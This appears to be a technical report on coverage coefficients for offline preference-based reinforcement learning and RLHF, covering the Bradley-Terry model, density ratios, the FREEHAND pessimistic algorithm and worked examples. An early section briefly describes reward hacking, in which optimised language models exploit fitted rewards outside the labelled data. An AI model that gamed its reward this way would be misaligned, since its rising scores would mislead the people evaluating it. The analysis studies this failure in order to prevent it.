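# Coverage measures for general reward function classes in offline preference-based reinforcement learning

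## Preference data, reward classes and the problem of coverage

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from a fixed set of human comparisons. "Offline" means that no comparisons are added after the set is collected. People look at pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. A learning algorithm uses these marks to fit a reward model, a function that gives every output a number. Further training then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing outputs, such as a language model with particular weights) that scores well under the fitted reward. The approach is best known from language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, but researchers also apply it to games and robots.

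The comparisons test the fitted reward only on outputs that people saw, and the optimised policy may produce quite different ones. A coverage measure bounds how wrong the reward can be on a given policy when its error on the comparison data is small. The bound depends on the reward class, the set G of reward functions that the algorithm may fit.

### What a comparison reveals

For a language model, each record in the dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is preferred. For a robot or a game, it contains two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and a label showing which is preferred. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) work with trajectories in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) treat a whole response as one action in *The Importance of Online Data*. This loses little for text, because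 adding a token to a sentence has a deterministic result. Below, "response" also covers trajectories wherever the difference does not matter.

Nearly all of the theory assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. There is a true reward r*, and a person shown responses a and b to a prompt x prefers a with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

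If option a has reward 3 and option b has reward 2, the gap is 1 and people choose a about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to about 88%, and no gap gives an even split. The function σ that turns the gap into a probability is called the link function. Zhan and colleagues allow any increasing function in place of σ.

The link flattens for large reward gaps. A gap of 5 gives a 99.3% probability of preferring the higher-reward response and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so telling them apart takes many labels. Error bounds therefore include a factor κ, which is one divided by the smallest slope of the link over the possible gaps. This factor comes from learning from choices and is unrelated to coverage. It is about 5 when rewards span a range of 1 and about 150 when they span a range of 5. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, regard this exponential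 growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 103 and 102 predict the same 73% as rewards of 3 and 2, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero point of the scale. When both responses answer the same prompt, one can also add any function of the prompt to the reward, such as 10 points for every question about cookery and 50 for every question about law, without changing any predicted preference. Such a shift does not affect the choice among responses to one prompt, but it does matter for stating errors. "The reward of this policy is off by 2" is meaningful only relative to a baseline. The usual remedy is to subtract the average reward under a reference distribution, which is some known distribution over responses. Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons.

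### Fitting the reward

The standard fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the r in G that gives the observed labels the highest probability. This r maximises the sum of log σ(r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻)) over the dataset, where a⁺ is the preferred response and a⁻ is the rejected one.

Recovering anything like r* this way requires the class to contain r*, an assumption called realizability. With comparison data, a weaker assumption is enough. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires only that r* equal some member of the class plus an arbitrary function of the prompt, because that function cancels from the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt.

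The class also has to be small enough to learn. Its covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of G lies within ε of one of them, and the logarithm of this number plays the role of the parameter count in ordinary regression. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, Zhan and colleagues bound the logarithm of the closely related bracketing number by a constant times d log(BR/ε), where B and R limit the size of the weights and of the features. If the class lets each of M responses take any value between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly M log(1/ε). With N comparisons, the mean squared error on reward differences in the data scales roughly as κ² times this logarithm, divided by N.

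A small covering number makes the fitted reward accurate on the data but does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. This is true even for a class with only two reward functions, r* and one alternative. If they agree on every response in the data and differ on all others, more comparisons of the same responses will not distinguish them.

### Small error on the data, large error on the policy

Let g = r − r* be the error function of a candidate reward r. Suppose g is zero except on one response, which r overrates by 3 and which makes up one in a thousand responses in the data. The root-mean-square error on the data is √(0.001 × 9), or about 0.095, and only about one comparison in five hundred includes the overrated response. But for a policy that always gives that response, r overstates the reward by the full 3 points.

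Optimisation makes this worse than chance alone would, because searching for a policy with high fitted reward also favours responses where g is large and positive. These are easiest to find where the data were too thin to correct the fit. Huang and colleagues describe language models drifting in this way outside the region that the labelled data cover, so that their scores keep rising while their true quality falls. This is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. Requiring r to be accurate at every response would rule it out, but Song and colleagues call that unrealistic, because supervised learning can be expected to deliver at most accuracy on average over the distribution that supplied the data.

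### Pessimism, and which policies need coverage

Part of the problem comes from how the policy is chosen. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain this with a bandit problem, a choice among a few options ("arms"), each with its own average reward. The table gives a three-arm example with invented numbers. The interval around each estimate is wide where data are scarce, and rewards are measured from a common baseline.

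| Arm | Share of the data | True reward | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 8 | 7.2 | 5.9 to 8.5 |
| B | 1% | 3 | 9.0 | 2.0 to 16.0 |
| C | 69% | 7 | 7.1 | 6.3 to 7.9 |

A greedy algorithm picks the arm with the highest estimate, which is arm B, and loses 5 points relative to the best arm. A pessimistic algorithm picks the arm whose interval has the highest lower end, which is arm C, and loses 1 point.

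The pessimistic choice also limits the loss. If the intervals contain the true values, arm C's reward is at least the lower end of its interval, which is at least as high as the lower end of arm A's. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between A's true reward and its lower end, here 8 − 5.9 = 2.1. This bound does not depend on the very wide interval around B.

Greedy optimisation needs all-policy coverage, meaning data on every policy it might choose, whereas pessimism needs single-policy coverage, meaning data on the one target policy to which the learned policy is compared. The target is often the optimal policy, but if the data don't cover that policy at all, the guarantee still holds against any decent policy they do cover. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the all-policy requirement as often too restrictive in practice, and much of the theory of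 the past few years has tried to remove it.

Lee and colleagues bound the loss of both the greedy and the pessimistic policy. For a single prompt, their bound for the greedy policy is 2γ√(C − 1). Here γ is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on the data, after subtracting each prompt's average, and C is one divided by the data's probability of the rarest response that at least one reward in the class would rank first. The bound for the pessimistic policy has the same form, but C is one divided by the probability of the optimal response. If the class in the example allows any arm to come first, the greedy bound is about 20γ, because of arm B, and the pessimistic bound is about 3γ.

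A general reward class has no table of intervals, so Zhan and colleagues keep every reward in G whose likelihood is close to the maximum. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over these rewards, after subtracting each reward's average under the reference distribution from the policy's value. They acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general. A simpler scheme subtracts a penalty that grows with uncertainty, but the version Lee and colleagues analyse requires knowing in advance both γ and how well the data cover each candidate policy. Language models are commonly trained with a penalty on the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Huang and colleagues show that this penalty is too weak to secure a single-policy guarantee, and replace it with a stronger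 one based on the ratio itself.

### Density ratios, and why long text defeats them

With pessimism, the data need to cover only a single target policy. The oldest way to measure this is density-ratio coverage, the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over all responses y, where π is the target policy and μ is the data distribution. The ratio is infinite if the target policy can give a response that the data distribution cannot produce.

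The appeal of the ratio is that it carries any error from one distribution to the other. Averages under π are averages under μ with each response reweighted by π/μ, so if the ratio never exceeds C, then

E_π[g²] = E_μ[(π/μ) g²] ≤ C · E_μ[g²].

The average error on the target policy is therefore at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the data. In the example of the overrated response, C is 1,000, and the bound of √1000 × 0.095 equals the actual error of 3 points. Jiang and Xie state the inequality for an arbitrary function, so √C must be large enough to cover an error concentrated entirely on the one response where the data are thinnest.

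The ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data becomes impractically large for long text, because it is a product of per-token ratios. If the target policy is 1.1 times as likely as the data to choose each token of a 500-token answer, the ratio for that answer is 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Keeping it below 3 would require per-token ratios near 1.002, which leaves the policy hardly any room to improve on the data.

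Song and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens and reported KL divergences from the starting model of between 27 and 69, depending on the model and training method. A divergence of 27 means that the log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's averages 27, so the ratio itself averages at least e²⁷, or about 5 × 10¹¹. If the comparison data came from the starting model, as their analysis assumes, a guarantee whose sample size grows in proportion to this ratio would require hundreds of billions of comparisons, even for the smallest reported divergence and texts this short.

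Coverage conditions based on density ratios can be relaxed somewhat. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the largest ratio with the probability that the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, and find that next-token training can keep this probability low even where the KL divergence grows with the length of the text. But their result is about how well a pre-trained model covers its training distribution, whereas a policy optimised against a reward is meant to move away from its data. When states recur across trajectories, one can also take ratios step by step, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that these are much smaller than ratios over whole trajectories. In text, though, the state is everything written so far, so almost every state is as new as the response that contains it.

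### What a restricted class might save

Density ratios account for every possible error function, but a learner restricted to G can only make errors of the form r − r*, where r is in G. If G is narrow, the learner cannot make many of the worst errors.

Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data compare only the first two. The density ratio is then infinite for a policy that gives the third, and if rewards are unrestricted, the third response could have any reward. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, it must change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third, because the second is halfway between the others. If people prefer the second to the first 62% of the time, its reward is about 0.5 higher, so the third's reward must be about 0.5 higher again,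 even though the third response never appears in the data.

That inference relies on both the comparisons and the assumption that the true reward is linear in those two features. If the assumption is false, the inference can fail without any sign of it in the data. Zhan and colleagues build the restriction into the coverage measure. Their coefficient takes the worst case over G alone, and their algorithm's guarantee depends on it. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) states the same coefficient for prompts and responses. With a suitable reference distribution, the coefficient never exceeds the square root of the density ratio. The rest of this report examines how far below that bound it falls, and for which reward classes.

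## A coverage coefficient defined by the reward class

Zhan and colleagues (ICLR 2024) compare a candidate reward's error on the target policy with its error on pairs like those that people judged. Their class-dependent coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of target-policy error to error on such pairs, over all rewards in G. If the coefficient is small, a reward in G that fits the comparisons well cannot be far wrong about the target policy.

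### The definition

Let π be the target policy, ν the reference distribution, and μ₀ and μ₁ the distributions that supply the two sides of each comparison. For a candidate reward r with error function g = r − r*, the error on the target policy is

s(g) = E_ν[g] − E_π[g].

This is a shortfall, the amount by which r underrates the target policy relative to the reference distribution. If the true average rewards are 7 for the target policy and 4 for the reference, and r puts them at 5 and 4, the shortfall is 2. The error on the data is

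‖g‖ = √E[(g(y) − g(y′))²], where y comes from μ₀ and y′ from μ₁.

This is the root-mean-square mistake that r makes about the gap in reward between two compared responses. The coefficient is

C = max{0, sup s(g)/‖g‖},

where the supremum (the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest) runs over all r in G. The ratio counts as zero when both errors are zero, as they are for r = r*. It counts as infinite when r matches r* on the data but has a positive shortfall.

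The data error uses reward gaps because the labels depend only on these gaps, and it squares them because maximum likelihood keeps the squared error small. The shortfall is not squared, because a policy's value is a plain average of rewards. If r is 3 too low on half of the target policy's responses and 3 too high on the other half, the errors cancel and the policy's value is still correct. Errors do not cancel this way in stricter measures, which square each error before averaging or treat each response separately.

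A reward that overrates the target policy has a negative shortfall, so it adds nothing to C. As in Jiang and Xie's bandit problem, a pessimistic algorithm loses performance only by underestimating the target. The zero in the formula handles the case where every alternative to r* in the class overrates the target.

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot distinguish r* from a copy shifted downwards, such as r* − 10. Without the reference distribution ν, C would be infinite for any class that contains such a copy. Subtracting the average reward under ν cancels the shift, even one that varies by prompt, provided that the target policy and ν share the same prompt distribution.

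C cannot be calculated exactly from a dataset because r* is unknown. The largest ratio over all pairs of rewards in G, with the second reward in each pair replacing r*, is an upper bound on C because realizability guarantees that G contains r*.

### A target response that the data never contain

A small example shows how C can be finite when the density ratio is not. Each response either cites a source (a = 1) or does not (a = 0), and either includes a summary (b = 1) or does not (b = 0). The data contain responses of types (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), each with probability 1/3. The two responses in a comparison are drawn independently from this distribution, which also serves as the reference. The target policy always gives (1,1), which never appears in the data, so density-ratio coverage is infinite.

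Let the reward class contain the linear rewards r = w₁a + w₂b. The error function is then linear too, g = u₁a + u₂b, where u₁ and u₂ are the errors in the two weights. The table shows four cases.

| Error in the weights | Data error | Shortfall on the target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a too low by 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| a and b both too low by 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| a too low by 1, b too high by 1 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
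| a and b both too high by 1 | 0.67 | −1.33 | −2 |

In the second row, r is too low by 1 on (1,0) and (0,1) and correct on (0,0). Four of the nine equally likely ordered pairs contain (0,0) and one of the other responses, and r's gap is off by 1 in each of these. The mean squared error is 4/9 and its root is 2/3. On the target response, r is 2 too low, and on the reference it is 2/3 too low on average, so its gap between the two is 4/3 too small.

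No other linear error has a higher ratio. To see this, write the squared data error as uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference in attributes between the two sides of a comparison. Each attribute has variance 2/9 in the data. Their covariance is −1/9, because they never occur together. Taking the difference of two independent draws doubles these numbers, so

Σ = [[4/9, −2/9], [−2/9, 4/9]] and Σ⁻¹ = [[3, 1.5], [1.5, 3]].

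The target's attributes differ from the reference average by v = (1, 1) − (1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3), and the shortfall is −u·v. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds it by √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) times the data error, and equal errors in both weights, as in the second row, reach the bound. Therefore

C = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) = √(4/9 × 9) = 2.

If a linear reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the gaps between compared responses, it underrates the unseen response by at most 0.2 relative to the reference.

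### The FREEHAND algorithm

Zhan and colleagues call their pessimistic algorithm FREEHAND, short for "offline reinforcement learning with human feedback". J_r(π) denotes the average reward of policy π under r. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Fit a reward r̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward in G whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the log-likelihood of r̂. These rewards form the confidence set.
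3. Choose the policy for which the smallest value of J_r(π) − E_ν[r] over the confidence set is highest.

The slack is a constant times log(|G|/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure and |G| is the number of rewards in the class. For an infinite class, |G| stands for the bracketing number at scale 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons. This is the smallest number of pairs of upper and lower bounds, at most 1/N apart, needed to enclose the preference probabilities of every reward in the class.

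The procedure does not require knowing C. The confidence set becomes wide in directions that the data cover badly, and step 3 then assigns lower values to policies that depend on those directions. The penalty that Lee and colleagues analyse lacks this advantage. The reference average in step 3 is also easy to estimate by averaging over the recorded responses, which adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N). The search over policies and rewards is the hard part, although gradient methods can be used if a penalty replaces the cut-off.

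### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that r* belongs to G, that all rewards lie between 0 and some r_max, and that the labels follow the assumed link function. It first shows that step 2 does not eliminate the true reward.

A wrong reward can fit the labels better than r* by luck, but rarely by much. Divide the probability that r gives to the observed labels by the probability that r* gives to them. For a single comparison, the average of this ratio over labels generated by r* is

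Σ P_r*(label) × P_r(label)/P_r*(label) = Σ P_r(label) = 1,

where the sum runs over the two possible labels. Since the comparisons are independent, the ratio for the whole dataset also averages 1. A positive quantity with average 1 exceeds 1,000 with probability at most 1/1,000 (Markov's inequality). It follows that the probability of any reward in G beating r* by a factor of |G|/δ or more is at most δ. The log-likelihood of r* is then within log(|G|/δ) of the maximum. For a million rewards and δ = 0.05, this is about 16.8, however many comparisons there are. For infinite classes, the argument applies to the upper bounds in the brackets. Each of these adds at most 1/N to the total probability of the labels, so the average ratio for the dataset is at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is less than e.

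The next step shows that a reward with a high likelihood also has accurate reward gaps. If r predicts the wrong preference probabilities, each further comparison lowers its log-likelihood relative to that of r* by an average of at least twice the squared error in the probability. This deficit grows in proportion to the number of comparisons N, while the slack stays fixed, so every reward that remains in the confidence set must have a mean squared error in its probabilities of order log(|G|/δ)/N. Zhan and colleagues take the exact statement, which holds for all rewards in G at once, from earlier work on maximum likelihood.

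An error in probability translates into an error in the reward gap through the slope of the link function. The slope is at least 1/κ over the possible gaps, so the error in the gap is at most κ times the error in the probability. An error of one percentage point can hide an error of 0.05 in the gap when κ is 5, and of 1.5 when κ is 150. Altogether, every r in the confidence set satisfies

‖g‖ ≤ t_N, where t_N = κ√(c log(|G|/δ)/N)

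and c is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

Pessimism now removes every policy except the target from the calculation. Let V_r(π) = J_r(π) − E_ν[r] be the value of a policy relative to the reference, let L(π) be its smallest value over the confidence set, and let π̂ be the policy that FREEHAND returns. Then

J_r*(π) − J_r*(π̂) = V_r*(π) − V_r*(π̂) ≤ V_r*(π) − L(π̂) ≤ V_r*(π) − L(π).

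The equality holds because the reference average cancels. The first inequality holds because r* is in the confidence set, so the true value of π̂ is at least its worst-case value. The second holds because π̂ has the highest worst-case value of all policies, including the target. The remaining gap between the target's true value and its value under the least favourable reward in the set is the shortfall s(g) of that reward.

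By the definition of C, the shortfall is at most C‖g‖, and so

J_r*(π) − J_r*(π̂) ≤ C t_N = Cκ√(c log(|G|/δ)/N).

To bring the loss down to ε, it is enough to have a number of comparisons of order

N ≈ C²κ² log(|G|/δ)/ε².

In the example with two attributes, FREEHAND loses at most 2t_N relative to a policy whose only response is absent from the data.

For robots and games, step 3 also requires a model of how states respond to actions. When these dynamics are unknown, Zhan and colleagues fit them from the same trajectories and take the worst case over dynamics as well as rewards. The bound then has a second term with its own coefficient. This coefficient compares the error in predicted next-state probabilities under the target policy with the error on the data. It involves only single steps, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

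### What each factor costs

The size of log|G| determines how many comparisons are needed to make the fitted reward accurate on pairs like those in the data, and C determines how much of that accuracy carries over to the target policy. C can be infinite even when log|G| is tiny, as in the earlier class of two rewards that agree on the data. An unrestricted class over a million responses has a very large log|G|, but C is at most √2 if no response is more than twice as likely under the target policy as in the data.

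Squaring the number of rewards in a class, from a million to a trillion, roughly doubles the number of comparisons required, while doubling C quadruples it. The number required also grows with the square of the link constant κ, which depends only on the range of rewards. Increasing that range from 1 to 5 multiplies the number required by almost 900.

The exponent on C depends on the algorithm. *Sail into the Headwind* drops the cut-off in step 2 and lets the adversarial reward range over all of G, with a penalty for fitting the labels badly. Its guarantee also holds for general reward classes, but the loss grows as (C² + 1)/√N, compared with C/√N for FREEHAND. The C² arises because a reward with data error t can have a shortfall of Ct, which the penalty offsets by λt², where λ is the penalty's weight. The difference Ct − λt² is largest at t = C/(2λ), where it equals C²/(4λ). Setting λ proportional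 to C would reduce the loss to order C, but the user does not know C. With C = 20, the factor is about 400 instead of 20. The number of comparisons required grows as C⁴.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses Zhan and colleagues' coefficient in a similar objective, with a base policy as the reference. When the method trains a language model directly, without a separate reward model, the subtracted reference average becomes a loss that trains the model to imitate the reference responses. *Sail into the Headwind* derives a similar term. In both methods, ordinary supervised training on preferred responses serves the function of the reference distribution.

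### Between zero and the density ratio

When the reference is μ₁, the coefficient never exceeds the square root of the largest density ratio between the target policy and μ₀. Call this ratio R. The shortfall is the average of g(y′) − g(y) with y from π and y′ from μ₁. An average is at most the root of the average square, so

s(g) ≤ √E_{π,μ₁}[(g(y) − g(y′))²] ≤ √(R · E_{μ₀,μ₁}[(g(y) − g(y′))²]) = √R · ‖g‖.

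With μ₁ as the reference, only one side of the pair changes distribution, from π to μ₀, so the bound contains one density ratio. With any other reference, the other side would change too, adding a second ratio. This is one reason to choose the reference from the data.

The bound holds for every class, but for trajectories, R is the ratio over whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that dependence on this ratio is unavoidable in some problems. The later *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* instead bases its preference guarantee on ratios for single state-action pairs.

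At the other extreme, C is zero when the target policy is the reference distribution, because the two averages in the shortfall are then equal. Zhan and colleagues note that this property is specific to preference feedback. A policy that reproduces the reference has a relative value of 0 under every reward, so the policy FREEHAND chooses has a worst-case value of at least 0. If r* is in the confidence set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference, even with very few comparisons. When the reference is μ₁, this means the chosen policy is at least as good as the behaviour that produced one side of each comparison.

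Between these extremes, C shrinks as the target moves towards the reference. In the example with two attributes, a target policy might behave like the data 90% of the time and give the unseen response (1,1) the other 10%. Every shortfall is then a tenth of what it was, so C falls from 2 to 0.2. The density ratio remains infinite however rarely the policy gives the unseen response.

A better reference can also lower C. *Sail into the Headwind* suggests using the responses that people preferred, since their distribution should be closer to a good policy. If each attribute adds 1 to the true reward in the example, (0,0) makes up about 23% of preferred responses instead of 33%, and C drops from 2 to about 1.85. This choice carries little risk when both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution, because no response can then be more than twice as common among the preferred responses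 as in the data, and the density-ratio bound rises by a factor of at most √2.

### Larger classes

Adding rewards to G can raise C but never lower it, because the supremum then runs over a larger set. It also makes G more likely to contain r*, as realizability requires, so choosing a reward class involves a tradeoff between keeping C small and satisfying realizability.

Adding a single reward to the class can make the coverage coefficient C infinite. In the example with two attributes, suppose we add the reward r* − ab to the linear class. The product ab is zero on all three kinds of response in the data, so the new reward gives the same prediction as r* for every label. But it is 1 lower than r* on (1,1), so C rises from 2 to infinity.

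Using the linear class avoids this only if the true reward is linear. Suppose there are enough comparisons to fix the rewards of (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) at 0, 1 and 1. The unseen response, (1,1), might have a reward of 2, if the benefits of a source and a summary add up, or 0, if people find a response with both too cluttered. The data would be the same in either case. The next table compares FREEHAND using the linear class with FREEHAND using a class that adds a multiple of ab and can give the unseen response any reward from 0 to 2.

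| True reward of (1,1) | Choice and loss with linear rewards | Choice and loss with the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1,1), loss 0 | (1,0) or (0,1), loss 1 |
| 0 | (1,1), loss 1 | (1,0) or (0,1), loss 0 |

With the linear class, FREEHAND chooses (1,1) in both rows because the class allows only one extrapolation. In the second row, the class does not contain r*, so the first step of the proof fails and the guarantee does not apply even though C = 2. The larger class contains r* in both rows, but its worst-case reward for (1,1) is 0, so FREEHAND chooses a response that people have seen. The resulting loss of 1 in the first row does not contradict the guarantee, which gives no bound for a target policy with infinite C.

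### The error modulus

An infinite coefficient does not always mean that nothing is known about the target policy. The proof uses C only in its last line, to bound the shortfall of a reward whose data error is at most t_N. One can keep the exact bound instead. Define the error modulus as

ω(t) = sup{s(g) : r in G, ‖g‖ ≤ t},

the largest shortfall among rewards whose data error is at most t. The earlier steps show that the least favourable reward for the target has a data error of at most t_N, so

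J_r*(π) − J_r*(π̂) ≤ ω(t_N).

The earlier guarantee follows from ω(t) ≤ Ct. C is the slope of the lowest line through the origin that stays on or above the graph of ω. If no such line exists, C is infinite, even if ω is finite and small.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, study the counterpart of this function in transfer learning, where a model learns from a source distribution and predicts on a target distribution. Their "weak modulus of transfer" is the largest excess error on the target among models whose excess error on the source is at most a given size. They show that many established measures of the distance between two distributions are upper bounds on the modulus. For classification and regression, they prove that guarantees based on the modulus cannot in general improve on its value at the best achievable source error unless the learner has labelled data from the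 target. Those proofs do not cover preference labels, but they suggest that a sharper analysis would improve little on the modulus.

The table below gives the modulus for four reward classes. The first three use the example with two attributes.

| Reward class | C | ω(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards | 2 | 2t |
| Linear rewards plus a multiple of ab between 0 and 0.1 | infinite | at most 2t + 0.1 |
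| Rewards r* − θ²a − θab, for θ between 0 and 1 | infinite | √(1.5t) + t, for t up to 2/3 |
| r* and one alternative, with data error 0.1 and shortfall 10 | 100 | 0 if t is below 0.1, otherwise 10 |

In the second row, the data contain no information about the multiple of ab, so C is infinite unless the true multiple is 0. But the class limits the multiple to a range of 0.1, so it can add at most 0.1 to the shortfall. With enough comparisons, FREEHAND comes within about 0.1 of the target policy, which may be good enough. Hanneke and Kpotufe use the term "upper pivot" for the corresponding limit of their modulus as the source error goes to zero. This limit is the part of the error that no amount of source data can remove.

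The third class has no such floor. The interaction between the attributes affects its rewards on the data, but only slightly. At θ = 0.1, the reward of the unseen response is too low by 0.11, while the weight on a is too low by only 0.01. The ratio of shortfall to data error is 16 at θ = 0.1 and 151 at θ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as θ approaches zero. The modulus still tends to zero with t, and the loss with it, but more slowly than under a finite C. Because the shortfall is roughly the square root of the data error, halving the loss takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the 4 times as many that a finite C would require. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe power laws of this kind with a "transfer exponent", which is 2 when the target error grows as the square root of the source error.

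In the last row, C is finite but misleadingly large. Once t_N is below 0.1, the confidence set excludes the alternative, leaving only r*, and the loss is zero. The bound Ct_N is still almost 10 at that point and declines only slowly afterwards, because the definition of C still includes the excluded reward.

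## Averaged, squared and pointwise measures of coverage

The class-dependent coverage coefficient C lets errors on different responses cancel, so it can be small even when a reward is badly wrong about individual responses. Two stricter measures prevent this cancellation. One squares the errors on the target policy before averaging them. The other also takes the worst-case reward separately for each response.

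### Three ratios and their order

For a candidate reward with error function g, let e(y, y′) = g(y) − g(y′) be the error in the reward gap between responses y and y′. E_data is the average over pairs like those people judged, so E_data[e²] is the squared data error ‖g‖². E_target is the average over pairs in which y comes from the target policy and y′ from the reference distribution. Each supremum in the table is over all r in G.

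| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Squared mean error | sup (E_target[e])² / E_data[e²] |
| Mean squared error | sup E_target[e²] / E_data[e²] |
| Average pointwise divergence | E_target[ sup e(y, y′)² / E_data[e²] ] |

The squared mean error equals C² unless the most extreme errors in the class come from rewards that overrate the target policy. C excludes those rewards, so in that case C² is smaller.

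For any fixed class, each measure is at least as large as the one above it. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so (E_target[e])² ≤ E_target[e²] for every reward. Dividing both sides by the same data error and taking the largest value over G preserves the order. For the other inequality, the ratio e²/E_data[e²] for any reward r is at most the largest such ratio in the class on every target pair. Averaging over target pairs bounds the mean-square ratio of every r, and therefore the largest one, by the average pointwise divergence.

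In the example with two attributes, the target response is always (1,1), and its partner is equally likely to be (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1). The middle columns below use the error that gave C = 2, in which both weights are too low by 1 and the squared data error is 4/9. The last column uses the worst linear error for each partner separately.

| Partner | Size of gap error | Squared gap error over squared data error | Largest ratio for any linear error |
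|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Average | 1.33 | 4.5 | 5 |

The squared mean error is (4/3)² / (4/9) = 4. The mean squared error is 4.5, because the gap error varies with the partner. The average pointwise divergence is 5, because no single error is worst against all three partners. Against (1,0), for instance, only the weight on b affects the gap, and the ratio is largest when that weight is off by twice as much as the weight on a.

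### The linear form

For rewards that are linear in some features φ, let z = φ(y) − φ(y′) be the feature gap of a pair and u the error in the weights, so that e = u·z. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over data pairs, T the same average over target pairs, and v the average of z over target pairs. If Σ is invertible and the class allows errors in every direction, the three measures become

squared mean error: vᵀΣ⁻¹v

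mean squared error: the largest eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹T

average pointwise divergence: E_target[zᵀΣ⁻¹z] = the trace of Σ⁻¹T.

The first line follows from applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the mean gap, and the last line from applying it to each gap separately. The middle line is the largest value of uᵀTu/uᵀΣu.

In the example, T = [[2/3, 1/3], [1/3, 2/3]]. If the errors in the two weights have equal size and the same sign, the mean squared error is 1 on target pairs for every 2/9 on data pairs, a ratio of 4.5. If they have equal size and opposite signs, it is 1/3 on target pairs for every 2/3 on data pairs, a ratio of 0.5. These ratios are the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹T. The larger is 4.5, and their sum, the trace, is 5.

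With d features, the trace is at most d times the largest eigenvalue, so the average pointwise divergence is at most d times the mean squared error. No similar bound limits the gap between the squared mean and the mean square. If the target policy, the reference and both sides of each comparison all share one distribution, then v = 0 and T = Σ. The squared mean is then 0, the mean square is 1, and the average pointwise divergence is d, even though the distribution has not shifted.

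### Averages for policies, squares for predictions

FREEHAND's guarantee needs only the squared mean error, and a stricter measure would only weaken the bound.

An accurate average is not enough if the fitted reward will also rank the target policy's own responses, for example to pick the best of several drafts. Errors of +3 on one draft and −3 on another cancel in the average but can reverse any true gap smaller than 6. The mean-square measure limits such errors. In the example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on data pairs, it is at most √4.5 × 0.1, or about 0.21, on target pairs.

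Zhan and colleagues use a mean-square measure for the case where people compare single actions rather than whole trajectories. The labels depend on each action's advantage, which is the change in total reward from taking that action instead of the best one and then acting optimally. The algorithm estimates the advantages by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest estimate in each state, without pessimism.

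Action-comparison coverage, C_act, is the largest ratio of the mean squared gap error on target pairs to that on data pairs. In a target pair, the state and one action come from the optimal policy, and the other action is uniformly random because a greedy policy could wrongly choose any action. C_act is at most the product of three factors: the density ratio for states, the density ratio for the optimal policy's actions on one side of the comparison, and 1/(|A|p), where |A| is the number of actions and p is the probability of the least likely action on the other side. Data collectors can make the last factor 1 by choosing the actions on that side uniformly at random. They have less control over which states appear, but the data only needs to cover states that the optimal policy visits.

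The loss of this greedy algorithm can be bounded by a squared error when the best action beats every other by at least Δ. The algorithm takes a worse action only if the error |e| in the fitted gap is at least as large as the true gap, which is at least Δ. The loss from that choice is the true gap, so it is at most |e|, and therefore at most e²/Δ. The mean squared error falls as 1/N, so this bound on the loss does too. Zhan and colleagues therefore need on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of the usual 1/ε². They also prove slower rates under a weaker condition that allows small gaps with small probability. However, the result depends on a margin between actions that may not exist in open-ended text, where many responses are almost equally good.

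### A penalty for each response

Neither average identifies which responses have unreliable rewards. The pointwise divergence does, and an algorithm can turn it directly into a penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, define it for data in which each response has a noisy numerical reward:

D²(x, y) = sup over r and r′ in G of (r(x, y) − r′(x, y))² / E_data[(r − r′)²].

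Replacing the unknown r* with a second reward from the class can only raise D², so the order of the measures still holds. D² then depends only on the class and the distribution of prompts and responses, so one could calculate it before collecting any labels. For linear rewards, D² is φᵀS⁻¹φ, where S is the average of φφᵀ over the data. For an unrestricted class, it is one divided by the probability of the prompt-response pair.

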